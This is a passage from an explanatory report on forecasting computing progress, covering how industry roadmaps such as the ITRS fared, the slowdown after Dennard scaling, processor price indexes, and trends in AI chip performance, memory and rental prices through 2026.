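p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L)

If being unprepared costs the supplier four times as much as preparing unnecessarily, the supplier should prepare whenever p is above 20 percent, so it can be right to plan for something that probably won't happen.

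But Dennard was talking about Moore's law, and many of the losing bets were against smaller transistors. In the early 2000s, Intel lost by betting that clock speeds would keep rising on trend, and it had to cancel Tejas. Someone who only wants to know how fast computers will be needs the probability itself, which the tables never gave. They had only three colours, which described how well engineers understood the manufacturing problem.

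### How to score a conditional target

A missed target does not refute a claim of the form "if the trend is to continue, chips must have this property by this year". What refutes it is the trend continuing without the property. The two ways of scoring can give quite different results for the 2001 edition:

| 2001 projection | Scored as a forecast | Scored as a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Memory half-pitch of 22 nm in 2016 | Slightly too pessimistic | Met |
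| Successor to optical lithography about 2010 | Nine years too early | Wrong, because features kept shrinking without it |
| Gate length of 9 nm in 2016 | Wrong by a factor of about two | Wrong for transistor counts, which kept rising with longer gates |
| Clock speed of 28.8 GHz in 2016 | Too high by a factor of seven | Untested, because the trend ended |

The lithography projection is less accurate as a requirement than as a forecast, because the successor did eventually arrive but the industry had not needed it by 2010. If the clock-speed number is read as a condition for the trend to continue, it is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can always reply that the trend ended because the industry missed the requirement.

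Other checks still work if the numbers were targets. One is whether the figures for the current year were accurate, since a target for the current year makes no sense. The 2005 edition failed this check on clock speed. Another is whether the industry could meet all the targets at once. The 2003 figures for clock speed, voltage and power were inconsistent with each other, so the tables were flawed even as a list of goals.

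Kyu lists the memory cell area that each edition of the roadmap projected for a given year. The projection for 2005 rose from 0.038 square micrometres in the 2001 edition to 0.048 in the 2003 edition and 0.051 in the 2005 edition, as the contributors adjusted to slower progress. The projection for 2010 stayed at 0.0122 in all four editions from 2001 to 2007. For this measure, at least, the contributors treated the figures for near years as forecasts and those for distant years as targets. A fair assessment should judge the forecasts by their error, and the targets by whether the industry needed to meet them and could have done so.

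### What to ask before using a roadmap as a forecast

The ITRS record suggests several questions for anyone who wants to take a forecast from an industry roadmap:

- Did the contributors calculate the number from known engineering and costs, or did they work back from a trend they wanted to continue? If they worked back, which unexplained improvements make the figures balance?
- Does the first column match products that people can already buy, and could one product meet all the rows at once?
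- Did the contributors consider what customers would pay for? The cover of ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition System Drivers Abstract* (2013) carries a notice that the roadmap disregards commercial considerations for individual products. The cost of cooling was one such consideration, and it helped to stop the clock.
- Did the contributors have current data? Kahng reports that by 2013 leading companies were increasingly opting out. Students at Kahng's university were "predicting" designs that companies had already developed but would not share.
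- Who would lose if the number were lower? For the ITRS it was often suppliers and researchers who depended on continued investment, and for the product roadmaps that AI chip vendors now publish it is the vendor.

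## What happened to computing performance and prices after Dennard scaling ended?

The speed of a single processor grew by more than 50 percent a year until the early 2000s, by about 20 percent a year for some time after 2004, and later by much less. Performance growth slowed less for programs that can divide their work among many processors, especially if they could move to graphics processors. Economists still disagree about how much the fall in processor prices slowed. A forecast that extrapolated clock speed from 2004 to 2015 would have been wrong by a factor of about 19, while one that extrapolated performance per dollar for parallel work would have been wrong by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 6, depending on the trend chosen and on whether the buyer switched to graphics processors.

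### The speed of a single processor

Computing performance is usually measured with a set of test programs from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body that publishes how fast different computers run them. The blog post *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* analyses 5,052 SPEC results for 715 processor models. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) uses SPEC results only for Intel's desktop processors. Thompson (2020), a talk on the slowdown in computing, follows the trend up to 2018.

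| Analysis | Growth per year before the stall | Growth per year after it |
|---|---|---|
| *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* | 52% (1996–2004) | 21% (2004–2012) |
| Flamm | 58% (1995–2000), 33% (2000–2004) | 17% (2005–2016) |
| Thompson | 52% (1994–2003) | 23% (2003–2011), 12% (2011–2015), 4% (2015–2018) |

The analyses all find a large slowdown, but they rely on much the same test results, so they are not independent confirmation of one another. Software that automatically spreads a supposedly single task over several cores also complicates the measurements. The blog post leaves out the six test programs that benefit most from this, and reports that including them would not change the conclusion much.

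Flamm's figures show that performance growth had already slowed between 2000 and 2004, while clock speeds were still rising. This is consistent with the Pentium 4's design, which had short clock cycles that each did less work. After clock speeds stopped rising, performance kept growing because designers got more work out of each cycle.

The fast growth of the 1990s was unusual. According to the textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, processor performance grew by about 25 percent a year before the mid-1980s, mainly through better manufacturing. Growth then rose to about 52 percent a year as designers improved how processors work internally. Growth of 21 percent a year after 2004 was close to the older rate, but growth later fell well below it.

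If performance had grown 52 percent a year, a 2018 processor would have been about 530 times as fast as one from 2003. Thompson's rates for the same period imply that it was about 9 times as fast, so the shortfall was nearly 60-fold.

### More cores, and the work they cannot share

Chipmakers first responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Until then, a faster chip had sped up almost any existing program, but a program written for one core doesn't run faster on several. To use the extra cores, programmers had to divide the program's work into parts that could run at the same time, which is often difficult and sometimes impossible.

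Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction f of a program's work can be divided perfectly among n cores and the rest has to run on one core, then

speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ n]

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on one core, and 90 of those minutes are spent on work that can be divided among cores. With 16 cores, those 90 minutes shrink to 5.6, but the other 10 remain, so the program takes 15.6 minutes and runs 6.4 times as fast. With 64 cores, it takes 11.4 minutes and runs 8.8 times as fast. Adding more cores can never bring the time below 10 minutes.

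Hennessy, one of the textbook's authors, says in a 2020 talk that this law ended the "easy" multicore era. Flamm adds that cost is also an obstacle, because rewriting software for many cores is more expensive than buying faster hardware used to be. Studies of mass-market software find that its quality-adjusted price fell by only 6 to 20 percent a year, much more slowly than that of processors.

Some work does divide easily, such as a server handling many unrelated requests. SPEC tests this by running several copies of a program at once. On that measure, Flamm found that Intel's desktop processors improved by about 25 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. Both rates are higher than Flamm's 17 percent for a single task, but lower than growth in the 1990s.

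### Dark silicon

Adding cores also ran into the power limit that had stopped clock speeds from rising, because a new node no longer halved the power each core used. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) calculated the effect on future processors. They called the part of a chip that its designers could not use "dark silicon".

"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" starts from a four-core Intel processor made at the 45-nanometre node and keeps its budget for cores fixed at 125 watts and 111 square millimetres. It uses data on 152 processors to estimate how much area and power a core needs to reach a given speed. It then projects these estimates onto five later nodes and searches for the combination of cores that would run 12 parallel test programs fastest.

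"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" (2011) used transistor projections from the 2010 ITRS to calculate that 21 percent of the core area would be dark, or powered off, at the 22-nanometre node, due in 2012, and more than half at the 8-nanometre node. Average performance would rise 7.9-fold by 2024, or 16 percent a year, compared with 32-fold if it doubled at every node. Under Borkar's more cautious assumptions about transistors, the gain would be 3.7-fold by 2018.

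Both heat and a lack of parallel work limited the speedup. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave the cores practically unlimited power, eight of the 12 programs still ran no more than 10 times as fast, because too little of their work could be divided among the cores.

Even this pessimistic forecast relied partly on the roadmap's optimistic assumptions about clock speed. Under the ITRS figures, a 3.06 GHz Intel laptop processor would have reached 11.78 GHz at the 8-nanometre node. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues considered these figures much too optimistic, so they also calculated the cautious case.

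The prediction that power would constrain multicore chips was right. Flamm reports that desktop computers already lower their clock speed or idle some cores when users try to run every core at full speed. But designers could run all of the cores more slowly instead of leaving half of them switched off. Within months of the prediction, Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) objected in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* that switching cores off was not the best use of the available power.

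Designers of server chips added cores and reduced the power budget for each one. Each core in the original four-core processor had a budget of about 31 watts. An article by two processor engineers on the blog Computer Architecture Today gives a budget of 3 to 6 watts per core for later server chips with 16 or 32 cores.

The warning about timing was less accurate. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues thought extra cores might stop being the main source of performance gains as early as 2014, but core counts kept rising. Their growth forecasts of 14 to 16 percent a year also look low compared with the 25 percent Flamm measured. But that comparison favors the chips, because Flamm's figure comes from running separate copies of a program, which never have to wait for one another the way the parts of a parallel program often do.

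### Graphics processors and specialised circuits

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues got a very different result for ray tracing, which draws images by calculating the paths of light. Each point in the image needs similar calculations, most of which can run at the same time. The best design at the 8-nanometre node had 4,864 small cores, and only 8 percent of its area was dark.

Graphics processors (GPUs) have this kind of design. Most of their area holds arithmetic units that do the same operation on many numbers at once, with less left for circuitry that makes a single task run fast. GPUs were originally designed to draw images, but programmers adapted them to other parallel work, including scientific simulation and AI.

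A more specialised circuit performs only one kind of task. In *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, Dally, Turakhia and Han describe a chip design for piecing together DNA sequences that is up to 15,000 times as fast as an ordinary processor at one version of the task. They attribute most of the speedup in such designs to parallelism, and the rest to operations tailored to the task, better use of memory and less overhead.

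The slowdown in ordinary processors also made it easier to justify designing specialised chips. A specialised chip has a large fixed design cost, and it loses its advantage as ordinary processors catch up. Ordinary processors close a twofold lead in less than two years if they improve by 48 percent a year, but take nine years at 8 percent. In Thompson's example, a chip with a twofold lead needs sales of about a million to be worthwhile at the faster rate, but only 81,000 at the slower one. For a chip with a 100-fold lead, the required sales fall from 83,000 to 15,000.

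Specialisation still depends on better manufacturing. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, point out that much of the benefit of specialisation comes from finding a good way to use the available transistors. If the number of transistors stops growing, designers will gradually run out of better ways to arrange them for a given task.

### The first exascale supercomputer

Supercomputers offer another test, because their users have long written programs for thousands of processors. In 2007 DARPA, the US defence research agency, asked what technologies engineers would need by 2015 to build an exaflop (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) machine. Peter Kogge, who led the study, notes in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that the 2015 target allowed about half the time the previous thousandfold advance had taken. One of the study's questions was whether such a machine could run on no more than 20 megawatts and fit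 in 500 racks (Kogge 2009, slides).

The study group used technology roadmaps to design possible machines. In September 2008 it reported that existing trends were "insufficient" to reach exascale within five to ten years, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*. The white paper *Exascale Research* (2011) describes a design that the group based on technology expected in 2015. The machine would have used almost 70 megawatts, failed about every 40 minutes and had very little memory for its speed. The design also left out necessities such as memory error correction. When Kogge later included the missing details, the power estimate rose to more than 400 megawatts.

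In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine to pass an exaflop in the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. It reached 1.1 exaflops and used about 21 megawatts. Two Chinese machines had reportedly passed the mark in 2021, but their operators did not submit results.

The study group was therefore right to doubt the 2015 date, which engineers missed by six or seven years. Frontier's performance doesn't show that the estimates of 70 and 400 megawatts were wrong, since those were for 2015 technology. But its engineers got very close to the power target that had looked so difficult in 2008. A 20-megawatt exascale machine has to perform 50 billion FLOP/s per watt, and Frontier, which did most of its calculations on GPUs, achieved about 52 billion.

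IBM's Roadrunner, the first machine to reach a thousandth of an exaflop, used about 2.35 megawatts in 2008. Fourteen years later, Frontier was roughly 1,070 times as fast but used 9 times as much power, so the work done per watt rose about 119-fold, or 41 percent a year. Extrapolating speed alone would hide the part of the gain that came from using more power.

### Did processor prices stop falling?

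The price of computing is hard to measure because the product keeps changing. The official US price index for processors largely avoids this problem by tracking the price of the same model over time, which works well if sellers cut the price of an old chip when a better one arrives.

Until the early 2000s, Intel lowered the list prices of its older processors. Byrne and colleagues found that it cut the price of every desktop processor introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its introduction. It did the same for about 60 percent of models introduced from 2004 to 2009, and about 20 percent of later ones. Intel may have changed its pricing, or it may have given discounts that its list did not show. Either way, buyers could get a much better new chip for about the same money, but a price index that tracked old models would show hardly any decline.

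Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality. For each pair of neighbouring years, they fitted

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 if the price is from the later year, otherwise 0)

where d gives the change in price for a chip of the same performance. They measured performance with SPEC scores and preferred to use only prices from early in a chip's life, before list prices were likely to become misleading. They also tried replacing the SPEC score with technical characteristics such as clock speed and memory size, as Flamm does.

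| Average fall in price per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| SPEC performance, early prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| SPEC performance, all list prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Technical characteristics, early prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |

The methods agree before 2004 and then diverge. Byrne and colleagues conclude that prices kept falling at the old rate and that the official index did not show this. They argue that technical characteristics are a poor measure of quality after 2004 because clock speed dominates them. Their characteristics-based estimates show no improvement in chips between 2010 and 2013, although SPEC scores kept rising.

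Flamm thinks the unchanged rate is probably a statistical artefact. Buyers also care about features such as built-in graphics and low power use, which affect manufacturing costs too. A model that includes only performance may wrongly attribute the effect of these features to the passage of time. Flamm's own price index for identical Intel processors fell by more than 60 percent a year in the late 1990s, but by less than 10 percent a year after 2009.

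Flamm also found signs of a slowdown outside Intel's price list:

- **Memory.** Korean export prices for DRAM fell by 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by about 2 percent a year until 2016.
- **Contract manufacturing.** Nvidia and AMD complained that the cost of a transistor was no longer falling as it used to. Both skipped the 20-nanometre node for their graphics chips and waited five years before moving to a new one.
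- **Intel's costs.** Intel gave shareholders an index of its cost per transistor in 2015, without dollar amounts. It fell by about 17 percent a year from 2002 to 2014, well short of the 29 percent projected in the 2001 roadmap. The index includes suspiciously regular changes from node to node, so Intel may have estimated some of them from a trend.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *How Semiconductors Save Consumers Money* (2016) reports that the average price of a transistor fell much faster, by 36 percent a year from 1996 to 2015. This figure covers all kinds of chips, and because it is a single average over 19 years, it cannot show whether the fall slowed.

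Byrne and colleagues could not explain why the price index for computers had fallen so slowly if processors were still getting cheaper so fast, according to Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope*. They suspected that the computer index had measurement problems too.

For someone buying computing power, performance per dollar is simpler to calculate and more useful than any of these indexes. Byrne and colleagues report that the average list price of Intel's new desktop processors fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, with no sign of slowing. Performance on parallel work rose by 29 percent a year after 2004, so performance per dollar rose by about 45 percent a year (1.29 / 0.89). The same calculation gives 58 percent for 2000 to 2004, when performance grew by 41 percent a year.

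By this measure, progress slowed moderately. The official index is a poor guide to performance per dollar after 2009, because new chips were clearly getting both faster and cheaper. But Byrne and colleagues' figure of 42 percent also overstates how much the price per operation fell. In their later estimates, a chip that was 10 percent faster typically cost about 28 percent more, so the price of a given level of performance fell especially fast as that level went from the top of the range to the middle.

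Thompson's figures for performance per dollar are much lower, at 29 percent a year for 2004–2008 and 8 percent for 2008–2013. An earlier version of the paper by Byrne and colleagues gives the same 8 percent for the official index in 2008–2013, so Thompson's figures probably come from that index and share its weakness.

### Two forecasts from 2004

Two people in early 2004 could have predicted computing progress up to 2015 by extending different trends, one in clock speed and the other in performance per dollar on parallel work.

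According to Thompson's talk, typical clock speeds rose from 25 MHz in 1985 to 3 GHz in 2002, or about 32 percent a year. Intel's fastest desktop processor in early 2004 ran at 3.4 GHz, so a forecaster who extrapolated that growth rate would have expected about 75 GHz in 2015. The actual figure was 4 GHz. Using the 2003 roadmap would have lowered the forecast to about 34 GHz, still more than eight times the actual speed.

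The second forecaster could have used either the long-run performance growth rate of 52 percent a year or the 2000–2004 rate of 41 percent. Both versions below assume that chip prices fall by 11 percent a year. The outcome for ordinary processors assumes that the trends measured up to 2013 continued for two more years.

The evidence for GPUs is only a rough comparison of two products. A 3.4 GHz Pentium 4 CPU cost $417 in 2004 and could perform at most 13.6 billion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 980 Ti cost $649 in 2015 and could perform about 5.6 trillion, which is roughly 265 times as much per dollar.

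| Forecast | Projected gain, 2004–2015 | Actual gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 22-fold | 1.2-fold | 19 times too high |
| Performance per dollar, long-run trend | 360-fold | 59-fold on ordinary processors | 6 times too high |
| | | 265-fold on GPUs | 1.4 times too high |
| Performance per dollar, 2000–2004 trend | 160-fold | 59-fold on ordinary processors | 2.7 times too high |
| | | 265-fold on GPUs | 1.7 times too low |

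The second forecaster does much better because several ways of improving performance per dollar still worked after clock speeds stopped rising. However, the GPU result depends on a kind of chip that few people used for general computing in 2004. It also compares maximum speeds, which real programs rarely reach, and applies only to users who could rewrite their software and had little work that had to run on a single core.

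The ranking also depends on whether the official price index is right. If it were, extending its 2000–2004 trend would have overestimated the gain about 60-fold by 2013, a larger error than from extending the clock-speed trend.

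## What keeps AI chips improving, and how steady is the improvement?

Between 2023 and 2025, the computing performance that buyers of AI chips got per dollar grew about 49 percent a year, after inflation. Most of that gain came in one burst, when buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Since 2016, chipmakers have gained less performance from denser transistors than from smaller number formats, more silicon per chip and circuits built for matrix arithmetic. They cannot repeat all of those gains, and memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. In early 2026, a shortage drove up rental prices, so renters got less computation per dollar than a few months earlier.

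### Growth rates for AI chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 machines suited to training AI models. Its growth rates are based on the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started running, between 2019 and early 2025. Among these, performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, hardware cost by 1.9 and power by 2.0. The growth in performance came from both better chips and more of them, with performance per chip and the number of chips each growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

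The leading machine's performance grows 2.5-fold a year and its cost 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar rises only about 32 percent a year. At these rates, the leading machine becomes 98 times as fast in five years but costs 25 times as much, so a dollar buys about four times the performance. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues also had to estimate many costs, and expect 90 percent of their estimates to be within a factor of three.

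Later work mostly covers single chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fitted trends to 102 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, calculated the performance per dollar of all the major AI chips sold in each quarter. The ranges in the table are 90 percent intervals.

| Quantity | Data | Growth per year |
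|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance per chip | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 60% (50–70%) |
| | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 62% |
| | AI chips from all makers (Epoch AI) | 36% |
| 16-bit performance per watt | Leading AI supercomputers, including cooling (Pilz and colleagues) | 34% (25–43%) |
| | Nvidia's fastest GPU of each year (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 55% |
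| Performance per dollar | Leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit (calculated above) | 32% |
| | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit, not adjusted for inflation (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 41% |
| | AI chips sold 2023–2025, adjusted for number format (Epoch AI) | 49% (36–66%) |

The rates for performance per chip differ mainly because analysts treat two sudden improvements differently. Nvidia's data-centre chips gained 16-bit hardware in 2016 and matrix units in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for the early years and switch to the faster hardware as it appears, so their trend includes both jumps. They argue that this reflects the progress AI users experienced, which is reasonable for a history. But anyone who extends the 62 percent rate into the future assumes that chipmakers will find more jumps of the same size.

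Epoch AI's estimates of how fast AI chips become more energy-efficient are inconsistent. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which matches 40 percent annual growth. *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40 percent but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29 percent. The article's own example supports the lower rate, since Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of about 32 percent a year.

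Epoch AI estimates performance per dollar by dividing the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. It measures each chip's performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, so doubling the speed by halving the bits doesn't count as a gain.

Performance per dollar did not improve steadily. It rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while Nvidia's H100 dominated sales, and then roughly 100 percent a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. According to the same quarterly figures, spending tripled in 2024 but rose only 63 percent in 2025. Total performance purchased grew more evenly than either spending or performance per dollar, increasing about 3.8-fold in 2024 and 3.1-fold in 2025.

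The 49 percent trend is based on only 12 quarters of data and largely reflects that one change of generation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives this figure, although the underlying data end in 2025. Over the longer period from 2016 to 2025, performance per dollar rose about 37-fold from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300, which is also 49 percent a year.

### From the P100 to the B300

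The P100 could perform about 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's B300 of 2025, a version of the chip in the GB300, can perform about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 660 times as many. That gain is the product of the factors in the first four rows of the table below. The other rows show how much power and memory grew over the same period.

| | P100 (2016) | B300 (2025) | Factor |
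|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 25 million | about 120 million | 5 |
| Area of logic silicon | 610 mm² | up to 1,716 mm² | 2.8 |
| 16-bit operations per second per transistor | 1,400 | 10,800 | 8 |
| Gain from a smaller number format | 16-bit | 4-bit | 6 |
| Power | 300 W | 1,100 W | 3.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.73 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 11 |
| Memory capacity | 16 GB | about 280 GB | 18 |

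These are peak rates from Nvidia's specifications. The B300 has 208 billion transistors on two dies, separate pieces of silicon that work as one chip. Each die is close to the 858-square-millimetre printing limit, so the table gives the chip's area as twice that limit.

Most of the eightfold gain in operations per transistor came in a single year. In 2017 Nvidia's V100 introduced tensor cores, units that multiply small grids of numbers. In each clock cycle, an ordinary core multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Each of the first tensor cores could do 64 of these multiply-and-add steps per cycle, enough to multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third. This suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large grids of numbers. The V100 had 38 percent more transistors than the P100 and used the same power, but it performed 5.9 times as many 16-bit operations. Operations per transistor rose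 4.3-fold in that one year, but only about 1.8-fold over the next eight.

Without that jump, progress looks slower. From the V100 to the B300, 16-bit performance rose 18-fold in eight years, or about 43 percent a year. It rose 2.3-fold from the H100 of 2022 to the B300, and nearly all of that gain came from using about twice as much silicon.

### Which gains can chipmakers repeat?

Transistor density rose fivefold in nine years, doubling about every four years. Manufacturers still plan further increases, but their roadmaps show the spacing of gates and wires shrinking slowly, and the next steps have been delayed.

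Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* models what would happen if transistors stopped shrinking at about 0.7 nanometres. The model is based on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and attributes nearly all their progress to transistor size and the number of cores. In the model, 32-bit performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s. AMD's MI325X reached the low end of that range in 2024, with about 160 trillion. The model leaves out tensor cores and stacked chips, so it doesn't forecast when AI chips will stop improving. It also treats node names as if they were still transistor sizes.

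Chipmakers can also keep adding dies to each chip. Two smaller dies can be cheaper than one huge one because a defect ruins less silicon, but the extra area still costs money and uses power, so this improves performance per chip much more than performance per dollar. It also makes it less clear what counts as one chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues, for example, count the two dies of a B300 as one GPU.

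Adding tensor cores was a one-time gain. Designers have since enlarged them and given them chip area that used to serve other users. For example, many scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's performance in this format peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell. AMD's fastest GPU of 2025 was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in this format. Nvidia has little 64-bit hardware left to remove. Since 2020, its tensor cores have also been able to skip zeros, which doubles their peak speed, but only if at least two in every four numbers are zero.

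Smaller number formats have the clearest limit. Halving the number of bits usually makes a chip about twice as fast, because the circuits are smaller and each number takes half the memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 would normally make a chip four times as fast. Nvidia's B300 is six times as fast because it has extra 4-bit hardware, which makes it 3.1 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, and developers have to work around the lost accuracy. The number of bits could be halved only twice more, to 1-bit numbers with just two values. Epoch AI concludes that most of the easy gains were gone by 2025.

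Much of the speedup in the most striking claims about AI chips comes from these formats. Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, found that Nvidia's chips became about 1,000 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic from 2012 to 2025, and up to 10,000 times as fast if the latest ones use 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that "Huang's law", a rate of progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, mixes number formats and is nearly double the rate they measured.

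Epoch AI's adjustment for bits does not fully remove this effect, because of the extra 4-bit hardware. By its measure, the GB300 offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the H100. In 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, the ratio would be only about 1.5 times.

Power per chip has nearly quadrupled since the P100. AI companies, unlike buyers of desktop computers, are willing to pay for liquid cooling, and their chips spread the heat over much more silicon. Power density, measured as total power divided by logic area, rose by only about 30 percent, from about 49 watts per square centimetre for the P100 to 64 for the B300.

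Chips still need electricity, and their efficiency in a fixed number format has improved slowly in recent years. The H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt and the B300 about 2.0 trillion, an improvement of about 13 percent a year. Liang found that 16-bit efficiency rose about 100-fold from 2012 to 2025, a tenth of the gain in speed.

### Memory has not kept up

An AI chip keeps a small amount of data on the logic die, in a kind of memory cell that has almost stopped shrinking. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all advanced AI chips. In its 5-nanometre process, a standard cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres. The cell in the first 3-nanometre version was about 5 percent smaller, but the cell in the more widely used second version was no smaller than the 5-nanometre one. A designer who moves to the newer process can fit more arithmetic circuits into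 the same area, but hardly any more memory.

The rest of the data sits in DRAM. DRAM density now only about doubles in a decade, whereas at the 1980s pace it would grow about 25-fold. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM placed next to the logic and connected to it by thousands of wires. Much of the recent growth in memory per chip has come from using more stacks and making them taller.

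Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity and bandwidth each grew by about 23 percent a year across Nvidia's data-centre chips, compared with 62 percent for 16-bit performance. Per dollar, capacity grew by 9 percent a year and bandwidth by 8 percent, while 16-bit performance grew by 41 percent.

As a result, programs have to do more work with each piece of data to keep the chip busy. In the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, the P100 could perform about 29 operations on 16-bit numbers, and the B300 can perform about 280. A language model writes its reply one short piece of text at a time, and the chip has to read a large part of the model's stored numbers for each piece. Memory bandwidth often limits this step, as Liang points out, and when it does, faster arithmetic makes little difference. Operators compensate by answering many users with each reading of the model, although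 each user may wait longer.

*The Memory Triopoly*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, notes that HBM stacks fit along only two of the processor's four edges. With limited room for more stacks, manufacturers have to build taller stacks or make each one faster.

Peak speed can also understate progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal for agents. It covers only one year, but it suggests that newer systems have improved where older ones were weakest.

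### What computing power cost in 2026

Buyers of new AI chips got much more performance per dollar in 2025 than in 2024, but there is no comparable measure for 2026 yet. Renters of existing chips paid more for the same hardware in early 2026.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The chip was the same, so a dollar bought 28 percent less computation. Demand from AI companies and their users grew so quickly that even older chips sold out. Before late 2025, most people in the market had expected rents to fall as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, surveys more than 100 market participants for its index, but it also helps arrange rentals and sells its data.

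Other figures support this. Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, an investor's blog post based on marketplace data, reports that the price of renting a B200 without a long contract rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in spring 2026. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks prices advertised by 75 providers. The median for chips released from 2020 to 2023, such as the H100 and A100, rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

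Sarı's median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45. This increase doesn't measure how much the price of a given chip changed, because the group includes Blackwell chips that were hardly available to rent in 2024 and the mix of listings changes from month to month.

Memory prices rose much faster than chip rents. SemiAnalysis estimates that contract prices for two common types of DRAM were about four and five times as high in early 2026 as a year earlier. Server manufacturers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, so some operators delayed or cancelled new data centres. That left fewer chips to rent and pushed rents up further.

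Memory was already the largest part of an AI chip's production cost. According to Epoch AI, HBM rose from 52 percent of component spending in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, though uncertainty in component prices means the later share could be anywhere from 54 to 73 percent. The logic dies accounted for only about 13 percent. TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, but at that share, a 50 percent increase in them would add only 6 or 7 percent to component costs. For the same reason, cheaper transistors alone can no longer make an AI chip much cheaper to build.

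### Why the different prices move apart

The price of a chip depends on what buyers will pay as well as on what it costs to make. In 2025, component spending for the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon came to about $52 billion. Spending on finished chips that year was about $196 billion, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures. Components were therefore only about a quarter of the price, although the two totals don't cover exactly the same chips. Designers also have other costs, such as research. If competition forced Nvidia to accept a smaller margin, performance per dollar could keep rising even if production costs stopped falling, but only until the margin could shrink no further.

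A chip's performance per dollar depends heavily on which price is used. Epoch AI prices Google's TPU v6e at what Google pays its suppliers, which gives it 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100. The figure for Nvidia's GB300 is 2.3 times, but its price includes Nvidia's margin. An outside customer would probably pay more for the TPU than Google does.

Export rules can also affect the price of computing. Nvidia's H20, a reduced-performance chip for the Chinese market, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, according to Epoch AI's figures. Its buyers could not legally import the H100.

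Rents can change even when nobody's costs do. An H100 bought for $30,000 and used continuously for five years costs about 68 cents an hour. The rent also has to cover the server, network, building, electricity and idle time, and the rest is profit. When chips are scarce, the owner can charge $2.35 instead of $1.70 for a machine that was paid for years ago. When chips are plentiful, the rent may fall below the full cost, because some income is better than none.

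A forecaster therefore has to say which price a trend describes. Production cost tracks the technology most closely, but chip companies keep it secret. Purchase prices matter most to companies that build their own data centres, while rental prices matter most to everyone else.

### What chip vendors promise

Vendors now publish their own roadmaps, which cover only a few years. In March 2025 Nvidia scheduled an improved Blackwell chip for the second half of that year, the next-generation Rubin for the second half of 2026, the larger Rubin Ultra for 2027, and another new generation called Feynman for 2028.

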